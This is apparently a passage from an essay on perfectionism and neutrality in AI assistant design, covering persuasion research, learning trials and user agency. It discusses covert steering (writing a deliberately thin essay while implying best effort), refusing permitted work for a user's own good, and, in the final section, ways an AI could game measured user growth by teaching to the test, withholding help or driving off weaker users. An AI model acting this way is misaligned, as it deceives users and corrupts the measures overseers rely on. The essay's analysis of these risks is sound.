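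Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques models used at the time by asking them 150 political questions, each phrased 20 ways. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checks of a small sample agreed with its classifications 75% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

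The researchers decided in advance that a model should answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints on these questions 68.8% of the time, which they counted as a departure from the desired behaviour. They may well be right about human rights, but their decision illustrates the asymmetry objection, because they had to take a side to decide which disagreements an AI should respect.

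Stray would have researchers ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides. If 80% of people who bet and 30% of people who disapprove of betting approved of one answer, and 55% of each group approved of another, the assistant should give the second. Stray bases this on the equal dignity of people, not the equal merit of their ideas, so the proposal doesn't confuse respecting a person with respecting his conclusions. But only views that many people hold, or that affect many people, count as sides. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, would keep several conflicting measures of neutrality because different groups mean different things by the word.

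Whether partial neutrality is good enough depends on the original objection. If the problem is paternalism or damaged self-respect, less of it is better, and mentioning the course once does less harm than mentioning it fifty times. But if the problem is that the company relies on a disputed view of the good, even-handed answers don't remove it. A company might have its assistant present all sides of every question because it believes open-mindedness is an excellence, which is a perfectionist justification for balanced answers. Conversely, a blunt warning about gambling debts takes a side but can have a neutral justification.

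Most arguments that neutrality is impossible concern effects, viewpoints and training data. Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept values such as tolerance. A developer therefore can't defend a perfectionist target merely by saying that no AI is neutral.

### Compromises, and who loses under each

Wall proposes a form of neutrality that perfectionists can accept. If several ideals of life are open to people in a society, have followers there, and can't be ranked by reason, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. It may still favour them over worse ideals. An assistant that followed this rule would not push the worker towards study over music, but it could push him towards either over betting if betting can be ranked lower by reason. He would then lose out, and if the ranking is wrong, he would get nothing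 in return. People with a new way of life might also lose out, because the rule protects only ideals that already have followers. Someone must also decide which ideals reason can rank, and for an AI that would probably be the developer.

Another compromise is to have many models with different values, similar to the market in sets of values that Laukkonen and colleagues want. The worker could choose an assistant that approves of betting, and his neighbour could choose a strict one. Mang warns that a state that promoted many conflicting doctrines would probably offend everybody, since the doctrines can't all be true. That criticism doesn't apply to separate companies, because none of them has to endorse the others' values. The people who lose out are employees who have to use whatever their employer chose, people whose language only one good model supports, and children, who can't leave. Society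 may also lose out if hostile groups each trust only their own AI, which is why *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* prefers shared sources.

Developers could also let the public choose a model's values. This would give users some of the control that citizens have over a government, and Fisher and colleagues encourage research on democratic input, though they warn of majority bias. Quong would not accept a vote as sufficient. If a majority voted for assistants to discourage gambling because it is unworthy, the justification would still be perfectionist, even if the vote were fair. Some minorities would also lose every vote. In a worldwide vote, the woman in Taipei might find that people with no tradition of filial piety had decided what her assistant could say about it. A religious majority could likewise use a national vote to impose its ideal on everyone else.

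Full neutrality also leaves some people worse off. Raz argues that valuable ways of life need political support, and that many cherished parts of a culture might not survive without it. If a betting company's assistant urges the worker to place one more bet, and his own assistant doesn't mention what else he might do with the evening, he hears only from the company that profits when he loses.

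## Which means of improving people are permissible

A designer who decides that an assistant may favour study over betting still has to decide how the assistant may act on that preference. Mentioning an evening course and hiding the betting odds serve the same view of the good life, but most people would object far more to hiding the odds.

### One essay, five responses

Suppose a history student asks her AI assistant for a finished essay on the causes of the French Revolution. The essay is ungraded practice, so writing it for her would not deceive anyone. Suppose also that a busy adult, a baker, asks for a finished essay about her street, which she has promised to the local history society for its newsletter. The table lists five means of improving them, from least to most intrusive.

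| Means | The student | The baker |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching on request | The assistant writes the essay, and explains how to build an argument if she asks | It writes the essay, and gives advice on writing if she asks |
| Offering to teach | It writes the essay and offers to help her plan the next one herself | It writes the essay and offers to help her add her own memories |
| Coaching by default, with an opt-out | It asks which cause she thinks mattered most, but writes the essay if she says "just write it" | It asks what she remembers of the street, but writes the essay if she would rather not say |
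| Withholding finished work | It comments on her drafts and refuses to write the essay | It does the same, so she writes after closing time or breaks her promise |
| Covert steering | It writes a deliberately thin essay and lets her think it did its best, so that she will improve it | It does the same, and the society prints the thin essay |

In the first four rows, getting a finished essay becomes harder. It takes no extra effort from the woman at first, then a sentence, and finally a search for another assistant. Covert steering may take less of her time than a refusal does, but it is more intrusive because she cannot object to influence she doesn't know about. The order is only approximate, since a coach that hides the opt-out or repeats its offer every day can intrude more than an assistant that refuses and names another that will help.

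The student's essay is mainly a way of learning history, whereas the baker needs the essay itself. A perfectionist may think the baker would also gain from writing it, but she has other things to do with her evening, and the assistant knows little about them. It may not know whether it is talking to the student or the baker. Its default behavior should therefore be easy to correct.

### Why a perfectionist might hold back

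Perfectionists can object to the more intrusive means without accepting neutrality. Kant's point that many excellences require self-direction applies to the essay. An assistant can refuse to write it, but it can't make the student weigh the price of bread against the ideas of the Enlightenment, and she might copy three web pages instead. But this shows only that pressure often fails. Schools make children practise reading, and most of them learn to read, so a designer could agree with Kant and still use pressure wherever it works.

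Mill gives a reason to hold back even then. He considered individuality part of a good life, so forcing someone into a better life removes some of what would make it good. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay about AI advice, stresses his claim that people develop judgement only by making choices, just as they strengthen muscles by using them. The value of individuality helps explain Mill's harm principle, under which governments may coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

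The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why individuality should outweigh every other good. A ban on a dangerous drug might save many people from ruin while restricting the individuality of only a few. An assistant that weighed individuality against other goods in this way could decide that refusing to write one essay for the student would improve her understanding a good deal while restricting her individuality very little, and then decide the same about every essay until she graduated.

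Raz's view permits more interference than Mill's. He thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so removing a worthless option may do them no harm as long as enough worthwhile ones remain. He would even allow coercion to prevent people from harming themselves. The baker is fairly safe from interference on this view, because having the essay written so that she can put her children to bed is a worthwhile option. A student who wants to spend the evening watching videos is less protected.

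Mill and Raz both treat autonomy as a good to promote, and an AI that promotes autonomy might restrict it now to increase it later. Joel Feinberg treats autonomy as a sovereign right, which others may not infringe even when infringing it would be best for the person. A designer who never wants the assistant to overrule the student for her own good needs a rule like Feinberg's. Giving autonomy a heavy weight is not enough, because a sufficiently confident AI will find cases where other goods seem to outweigh it.

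Perfectionists may also doubt their own competence. Governments that try to promote friendship directly could easily do more harm than good, and an assistant that knows the student only from her messages has similar limits. This doubt works better as a warning about particular cases than as a general objection, because if it rules out every attempt to promote the good, it may also rule out attempts to enforce justice. In an extreme case, officials might serve perfectionist ends best if none of them believed in perfectionism. Similarly, a company could hope that its assistant makes people wiser but train it only to answer well.

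### The endorsement constraint

Will Kymlicka argues for the endorsement constraint. If he is right, it is pointless for an AI to refuse to write a student's essay unless she comes to see some value in writing it herself.

How much the constraint rules out depends on what endorsement requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that offers people a tax break for visiting art museums, although many of them have no opinion about the value of art. These visitors gain nothing if endorsement means positively affirming an activity's value, but they may well gain something if it only means not feeling alienated from the activity. The constraint is most convincing for religious worship, which can hardly improve the life of someone who sees no value in it. Critics think its defenders generalise too quickly from such examples, and a bored student may still understand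 the Revolution better after writing about it.

Hurka argues that the constraint counts against forcing people into an activity, but much less against closing off a worthless one, because they can still choose among the rest by their own values. Ronald Dworkin answers that living well means responding skilfully to the challenge one's life presents, and that others don't improve the challenge by narrowing it in advance. His reply relies on a disputed view of the good life. Hurka's distinction is hard to apply to the student. If she can't get a finished essay, she must write one or go without, so closing off that option comes close to forcing her to write.

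The constraint also has trouble with endorsement that the steering itself produces. Suppose the assistant steers the student towards writing all year, and by June she loves it. She now endorses writing, whether the assistant coached her openly or tricked her. The Cosmos Institute essay describes how this could happen gradually. A woman takes an AI's advice, which partly shapes what she wants the next time she consults it. After enough rounds, her wants and its recommendations match.

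An endorsement can count even if somebody else helped to produce it. Some children start the violin because their parents insist and come to love it, and few people would call that love fake. A better test than outside influence is whether the student would still endorse writing if she learned exactly how the assistant had influenced her. Open coaching would probably pass this test more often than trickery.

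But a designer can't use the test to choose a policy in advance, because the opposite policy may pass it too. If the assistant had written all her essays, the student might be equally happy with that in June, even knowing how she came to feel that way. Either policy can lead the student to approve of it, so her approval in June doesn't settle what the assistant should have done in September. Anthropic's test for reliance, whether a person would endorse it on reflection, has the same weakness if the reliance has changed the person.

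### Objections to gentle influence

An assistant can influence people without refusing them anything. For example, it could start coaching the student immediately but make her wait ten minutes for a finished essay. Jeremy Waldron objects that changing how attractive people's options are can be manipulative. The delay gives the student a reason to choose coaching, but that reason has nothing to do with the value of writing. Waldron also finds such measures insulting because they treat people as unable to decide on the merits. Quong adds that treating people this way denies their equal moral status.

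Dworkin accepts that other people's examples and enthusiasms will always influence us. But he thinks the environment they create should grow out of the free decisions of millions of people, and that a political majority has no right to impose it. He calls this principle ethical independence. A company that sets one default for all its users has an even weaker claim to impose such an environment than a majority does.

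Perfectionists reply that the right Dworkin defends is more modest than he claims. People are entitled to make the important decisions that shape their lives, such as whether to study history at all, but this doesn't protect them from all encouragement. Helping people decide also differs from favouring a particular choice. An assistant that asks the student what the essay is for may help her decide, whereas one that tells her writing is the best use of her evening favours an answer and is more likely to insult her. A nonhumanistic perfectionist who encourages her only because the world needs good essays isn't open to the charge of insult.

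George Sher replies to the charge of manipulation that some influence is unavoidable. Whatever a government does, it will shape people's preferences in ways that bypass their reasoning, or give them incentives. Sher argues that producing these effects on purpose doesn't by itself diminish people's autonomy any further. A government might even help people reason better by counteracting other pressures. Similarly, an assistant that instantly writes every essay influences people by making delegation the easiest option. But Sher's reply doesn't remove the insult, because that depends on what the influencer intends.

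Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, criticises Cass Sunstein's argument that nudges are inevitable. A nudge changes people's behaviour without changing their options, for instance by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus grants that some choices need a default, but argues that the way a choice is presented often makes little difference and that some of the known effects fade with experience. He also denies that every setting in which people choose was designed. Many old towns, for example, grew without a planner, and calling their layout "urban planning" would explain nothing.

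The comparison with old towns is less helpful to an AI company, because the company deliberately trains its assistant to respond in certain ways. But it can still choose a response for being clear and quick, without trying to change what students value.

### When the AI personalises its influence

A subsidy or a warning label is usually the same for everyone, whereas an AI could learn that a particular student gives in when she is tired. Koralus argues that personalised nudges are harder to hold to account. People who all see the same warning on a bottle of cola can argue about whether it should be there. If an AI nudges each of them differently, all they see in common may be a general notice that it does so, which he expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

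Sher's reply supports having a default, but not fitting the pressure to the student's weaknesses. The assistant has to respond to her somehow, and any response will have some effect on her, but it doesn't have to work out when her resistance is lowest and make its suggestion then.

Personalisation can also reduce pressure, since an assistant that knew about the baker's evening could leave her alone. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, reports that graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a significantly smaller effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them, and that the average person in a large sample would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing the labels. A uniform measure can therefore burden people who don't need it and do little for those who do.

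A designer can ask whether an assistant's way of influencing a user would still work if the assistant explained it. The assistant can say "I used a bakery as the example because you run one" without spoiling the explanation. Admitting "I waited until you were too tired to argue" would probably end the influence, so the assistant shouldn't use that tactic.

### How persuasive an AI can be

In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg describes experiments that compared AI with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, who competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two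 survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so an assistant's influence may depend on which company made it.

These results concern donations and political views, so they are weak evidence about how well covert steering would change someone's habits. An assistant that writes thin essays for a student changes how much work she has to do, even if her opinion of writing stays the same.

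Even when an AI argues openly, people may be unable to weigh what it tells them. Hackenburg attributes the AI's advantage to packing conversations with factual information faster than any human could. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. If the student receives thirty reasons in two minutes for writing her own essay, she has little chance to assess them. A designer who lets an assistant encourage people should therefore also limit how much it argues and how fast.

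### A model of help and paternalism

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's capability approach to distinguish help from several ways of wronging people. In their model, a person's functionings, the things she does and is, depend on her resources *x*, her own characteristics *c*, the society *s* she lives in, and the way *f* that she uses what she has:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

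Here *b* is a combination of functionings, such as studying history and playing in an orchestra. The set *Q* contains every combination open to her. The subset *Q*\* contains those that keep her above a minimum level of basic capabilities. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of these capabilities.

The person's own valuation, *v*, scores each combination separately on each of her life goals. It represents her informed and considered values, which may differ from what she wants at the moment. London and Heidari call a combination maximal if it is Pareto optimal, so that no other available one beats it on one goal without losing on another. An AI's action is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

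1. If she could live above the basic minimum before, she still can. In other words, *Q*\* does not become empty.
2. For every maximal combination she had before, she still has one that is at least as good on every goal.

Suppose the student's goals are to become a good historian and a good cellist, and she scores her possible evenings on each.

| Evening | History | Cello |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes the essay and she goes to orchestra rehearsal | 2 | 8 |
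| She writes the essay alone and misses the rehearsal | 7 | 2 |
| She writes it with coaching and attends half the rehearsal | 7 | 5 |
| The assistant writes it and she watches videos | 2 | 2 |

If the assistant could already write essays and now also offers coaching, it adds the third evening to her options. This evening is better than writing alone, and she keeps her other options, so London and Heidari would count the coaching as meaningful help. If the assistant refuses to write the essay, she loses the first evening. Neither remaining evening scores 8 for the cello, so the refusal violates the second condition, even though it might raise her history score from 2 to 7.

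If there were no rehearsal that night, the refusal could meet both conditions and still be unjustified paternalism. London and Heidari think that overriding a competent adult for her own good is justified only if all of the following are true:

- The one who intervenes knows what she would choose, by her own values, if she were well informed and had thought about it.
- She is unaware of a fact that would change her choice.
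- There is no way to tell her so that she can choose for herself.
- The burden on her does not outweigh the risks of leaving her alone.

They illustrate this with two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly boards a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. The paternalism would be unjustified if the friend had time to explain, or had misjudged where the man wanted to go. It is also unjustified for a daughter to have her elderly father monitored for his safety if he cares more about privacy.

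A chat assistant can nearly always explain, so if the student has forgotten that next month's exam includes a handwritten essay, it can remind her in one sentence and let her choose. London and Heidari see more room for restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk. Similarly, the student could ask her assistant in September to refuse to write complete essays for her until Christmas.

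Apart from the basic minimum, the standard in this model is the person's own values, so the model does not permit a perfectionist who thinks the student overrates the cello to overrule her. He can still use his theory to decide what the assistant should offer, and the model to limit how the assistant may influence her.

How we judge a refusal depends on what we compare it with. If the student could already get finished essays from the assistant, refusing takes an option away, but it takes nothing away compared with having no assistant. She may be able to get the essay elsewhere, which makes an open refusal less serious unless this is the only assistant her university allows. But if the assistant covertly steers her by giving her a thin essay, she has no reason to look elsewhere as long as she thinks it is the best available. In London and Heidari's terms this is deception, since the assistant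 controls her choice by controlling what she knows.

A general-purpose assistant may therefore teach either woman if she asks, or offer to teach her. It may also coach the student by default, as long as she can get the essay with a one-sentence request, but it should normally just write the baker's essay. If it can't tell which of them it is talking to, it can ask whether the essay is for a course. It should withhold finished work for a person's own good only if she asked it to, or if a teacher has openly set it up that way for a course she chose. It should not steer anyone covertly. Children need separate rules, because London and Heidari's model covers only competent adults.

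### Choice engines, Socratic tutors and co-reasoning

Sunstein wants AI to serve as a "choice engine", which learns about a person's situation and preferences and recommends what to choose. It could help people overcome a lack of information and present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. For pensions, a moderately paternalistic engine might make plans with high fees harder to choose, by requiring several extra clicks or showing an "are you sure?" message, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid them. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can improve welfare while respecting autonomy and dignity, but accepts that they could manipulate people and that legal safeguards are necessary.

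The Cosmos Institute essay objects that the engine would have to decide what counts as a bias. If the student prefers rehearsal to her essay, that could be present bias or love of music, and she might accept the engine's answer as a discovery about what she really wants. The essay also argues that the freedom to opt out means little to people who have lost the ability to judge when they should. Experiments would have to establish whether AI help has this effect. The objection is itself perfectionist, since it values judgement apart from the quality of the choices. It is weaker for choices like which refrigerator to buy, which few people need to make themselves to develop good judgement, and the baker may prefer to spend the time on decisions she cares about.

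Koralus worries that central recommendations would make people less able to adapt. Default pension plans often use index funds, for example, and if these stopped being a good choice, people who had never thought about pensions might be slow to respond. He would prefer an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student considers the important questions without trying to convince her of the tutor's own view. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which her judgement would stay the same whichever relevant questions she considered.

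A Socratic assistant might ask the history student why bread shortages elsewhere didn't lead to revolutions. If the question changes her mind, her new view is still her own. But Koralus doesn't want an AI to question people endlessly. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere, and the baker doesn't have to examine her reasons for wanting a newsletter essay.

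Questions can also steer people. Koralus accepts that a tutor's views affect which questions they ask, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher. An assistant that asked only about the joys of writing would be promoting writing, however open its questions sounded. Koralus recommends strong privacy, user control, and a market in which different communities offer their own sets of questions. This would make it harder for one company to choose everyone's questions, but a student still might not notice what her assistant leaves out.

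Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes an adviser for people who want to change. It keeps one model of who the user is and another of who she hopes to become, and gives advice intended to narrow the gap. Suppose the student tells it in September that she wants to write well, but in November asks for a finished essay and says she no longer cares about writing. The adviser may have misunderstood her in September, or she may have changed, or she may be making excuses because the essay is hard. An adviser that always holds her to what she said in September will ignore real changes, while one that always accepts what she says now will give in to every moment of weakness. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

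Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask the user what has changed, and whether she has managed other things that once seemed too demanding. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. If she doesn't convince it, it can leave its model of her hopes unchanged, but it can't veto her decision.

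Such an adviser could also shape the values it is supposed to report, which Lang calls the Interference Problem. If it tells the student that she is the sort of person who gives up, she may believe it and give up. Lang suggests that advisers should influence people cautiously by default and let users choose a stronger approach. He admits that informed consent is difficult when nobody can predict exactly how a personalised adviser will behave. He also notes that advertisers, friends and family already influence us. As with Sher's reply, the presence of other influences doesn't by itself justify influence fitted to one person, so Lang's proposal depends mainly on the user having asked for it.

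Because the student asked for this arrangement, her AI adviser may question her in November more persistently than an ordinary assistant should. But she should be able to end the arrangement without giving a reason, perhaps after a day's delay if she agreed to one in September. People sometimes give up an ambition for reasons they can't put into words, and an AI that can out-argue champion debaters would usually win if she had to argue her way out.

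## Testing whether an AI develops people's capacities

For a perfectionist, coaching a history student instead of writing her essay is worthwhile only if she becomes a better historian or writer. Her finished essays can't establish this, because the assistant may have contributed more to them than she did. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised final exam, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49%. The final may have been harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

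Performance with AI help is therefore a poor measure of ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work while one is practising and the other is delegating. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records mostly show people using skills they already have, so a company could collect many more records without finding out whether anyone had learned anything.

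### Three groups and three winners

Suppose a school randomly divides its pupils into three groups for a term of mathematics. One group has an AI that gives answers, another has an AI that gives hints, and the control group has no AI. The school tests everyone at the end of term, when pupils may still use their group's AI, if it has one, and again two months later without any AI.

| Group | Score at the end of term | Later score without AI | Change |
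|---|---|---|---|
| AI that gives answers | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| AI that gives hints | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| No AI | 60 | 62 | +2 |

Pupils whose AI gives answers score highest with help, and pupils whose AI gives hints score highest later without it. Pupils with no AI do best on the change between the two tests. That measure is misleading because much of the 80 scored by the pupils who got answers came from the AI, so their 30-point drop doesn't mean they lost that much ability in two months. An AI that aimed to keep this drop small could succeed by being less useful during the term.

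To measure growth, the school also needs to test pupils without AI before the term starts. Suppose every group averaged 50 on that test. Then the pupils who got answers learned nothing that lasted, those who got hints gained 15 points, and the control group gained 12. The hints added only 3 of those 15 points, since the pupils would probably have gained the other 12 without them.

A difference of 3 points is hard to detect. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15, the school needs nearly 400 pupils per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. About 25 per group would be enough to detect the 12-point gap between pupils given answers and pupils without AI. So a small trial can detect serious harm from an AI but will often miss a modest benefit.

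### After the help ends

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial much like this one, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with a plain chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a tutor whose instructions contained the correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints, not answers. The control classes had only their books and notes. In the table, scores are out of 100, and those for the two AI groups are the control group's averages plus the estimated effects.

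| Classes | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | 32 |
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |

The plain chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its pupils did no better on the exam than pupils with books. Yet pupils with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

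Bastani and colleagues found it more likely that pupils did worse because they had used GPT-4 as a crutch than because of its mistakes, although it solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" A later experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, supports this explanation. They gave GPT-5 the correct solutions to a set of fraction problems, and some of their 667 adult participants solved 11 problems with its help. Everyone then tried three more without it. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 71%, compared with 77% for the control group.

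Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints and 89% for people who ignored the AI. The groups had scored about the same on an earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles: people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

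Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied on-the-job learning by having 52 software engineers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven engineers who asked the AI only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who delegated everything averaged 39%, but these groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach.

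A perfectionist can argue that how well an engineer does without AI matters even if she will always have it, because understanding is good for her whether or not her job requires it. It also matters in practice, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills they considered most important for supervising an AI. They left out writing code so that syntax errors would affect the scores less. A good test takes away only the help that replaces the capacity being tested. For example, a teenager who directs a dozen AI agents should keep them during the test, but the examiner could plant faults in their work and see whether she finds them.

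### Whether AI can teach

These experiments are better evidence that AI can hinder learning than that it can improve it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford SCALE review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found only 52 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of 1,686. It concludes that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than students who have it produce their work, although neither use consistently improves learning.

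Hints don't always teach more than answers either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others with 199 American college students. Some got the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5 immediately, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. Those who got immediate answers scored higher on the later test. Those who had to wait felt more encouraged and more independent, and put in more mental effort. An assistant can therefore seem more educational while teaching less. But the answers came with explanations, which pupils who only ask "What is the answer?" may never read.

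The largest positive result comes from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of the lessons, and their pupils' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. But the pupils worked in pairs towards objectives their teachers had set and discussed the material as a class, so the trial doesn't establish what a pupil would gain from using Gemini alone at home.

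Nobody yet knows whether such gains last. Walker and colleagues found some gains that persisted for up to a week, and one American school study with no significant overall gain on a delayed test. Counting favourable papers won't settle the matter. Deming read 75 studies and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The proportions were almost the same among the 14 studies with verifiably preregistered plans, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that pool many such studies. All were favourable to AI, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

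### Experts who already have the skill

AI might also erode abilities that people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that may turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

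In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the inexperienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The final rate did not differ significantly from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. A small loss of skill remains possible, but one as large as in Poland looks unlikely for these doctors. The experienced doctors' rate did not rise with AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

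The Norwegian trial is awkward for both optimists and pessimists. The AI helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to persist after they took the AI away, but the doctors were not measurably better at finding polyps themselves.

### Scoring what an assistant says

Trials with people are slow, so developers might prefer to score a model's answers. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants support human agency, which the researchers define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape her future through her actions. For each of six dimensions, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups by similarity, and chose one from each group. Another model, o3, marked the assistants' replies, starting each at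 ten points and deducting some for every fault it found from a list. The table gives average scores for 20 models from 2024 and 2025.

| Dimension | Average | Results by developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 12.8% | Twelve models scored under 10%; one Anthropic model reached 66.9% |
| Avoid value manipulation | 41.6% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 50.2%; Anthropic lowest at 23.3% |
| Correct misinformation | 30.7% | Anthropic 34.8%, xAI 34.3%, OpenAI 34.0%, Meta 25.9%, Google 22.2% |
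| Defer important decisions | 38.7% | Anthropic 60.7%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, xAI 21.4%, OpenAI 21.2% |
| Encourage learning | 30.5% | xAI 48.3%; the others between 27.7% and 33.1% |
| Maintain social boundaries | 37.2% | All six Anthropic models were among the top eight |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In that test, an imaginary user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and a model scored well if it accepted that preference. By the same standard, an assistant should help Rawls's mathematician count blades of grass without objecting. A perfectionist might therefore prefer a model with a lower score on this test.

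Encouraging learning is the dimension closest to perfectionism, but its imaginary users ask to be guided without being given the answer. A designer who cared only about users' preferences would also want the model to guide them, because that is what they asked for. The test doesn't cover users who want the answer itself, such as a student who asks for a finished essay.

The marking scheme also assumes that students learn more from guiding questions than from being given the answer, which researchers are still investigating. A reply loses seven of its ten points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions. The feedback that taught Cao's students more would probably have scored lower under this scheme than the feedback that taught them less. People and o3 also agreed little about which replies encourage learning, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement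 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Sturgeon and colleagues call their results largely a proof of concept, and expect many effects on agency to be too subtle and slow for such a test to detect. The test is still useful for finding a model that gives the answer to someone who asked for a hint. A developer can run it before release, without waiting to see what users learn or forget.

### AI companions and social capacities

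*Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing* (*Inquiry*, 2025) applies perfectionism to relationships with AI companions. It predicts that companions, as people currently use them, will probably weaken the social capacities that help people flourish, and could isolate users from people who might become real friends. It suggests building companions as tools for practising conversation, so that users can apply what they learn with other people.

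The trials that Walker and colleagues review look more encouraging. Chan and others had 134 university students either discuss their social dilemmas with an AI companion every day for two weeks or write about them in a journal. The companion came in three styles, and all three raised students' social self-efficacy, their confidence in dealing with other people. In a six-week trial by Cachia and others, a well-being app improved college students' resilience and sense of social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

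Neither trial refutes the prediction. Both tools were designed for support, and talking through a quarrel with a flatmate is much closer to the practice the *Inquiry* paper recommends than to an evening with an artificial girlfriend. Two weeks is also too short for a friendship to lapse. Confidence differs from capacity, as the Turkish pupils who overestimated their exam results show. A better trial would follow ordinary companion users for a year and ask both the users and their friends whether the users listen, apologise and keep in touch.

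### How an AI could game measured growth

If a developer trains an AI to maximise growth in its users' measured abilities, their scores could rise in several ways without anyone becoming more capable.

The AI could make the test easier, or teach only what is on it. Bastani and colleagues paired every exam question with a similar practice problem. This is reasonable in an honest trial, but an AI that knew the pairs could drill pupils on those problems and skip the rest of the subject. The sign of either problem is that pupils improve on the AI's own test but not on one that outsiders write after the teaching has ended.

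The AI could also withhold help. If the developer measures growth from people's first week, an AI that explains things badly that week makes later progress look larger. If the developer rewards independence, the AI can answer less. People then finish less work, take longer or switch to another assistant, while their unaided scores stay the same. The developer can detect this by comparing them with a group that gets full answers and explanations.

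An AI could also score well on such a test by losing its weaker users. Liu and colleagues accidentally created a similar problem in their first experiment when they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could pass by copying its answers, so that group lost only 6 of its 191 members, while the control group lost 43 of 163, presumably its weakest. The control group then beat the AI group by 17 points. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI, the gap was 6 points. The original exclusion rule made the AI look worse, but an AI that discouraged struggling users until they left would look better. Signs of this kind of selection include unequal dropout rates and a result that shrinks when researchers count everyone who started.

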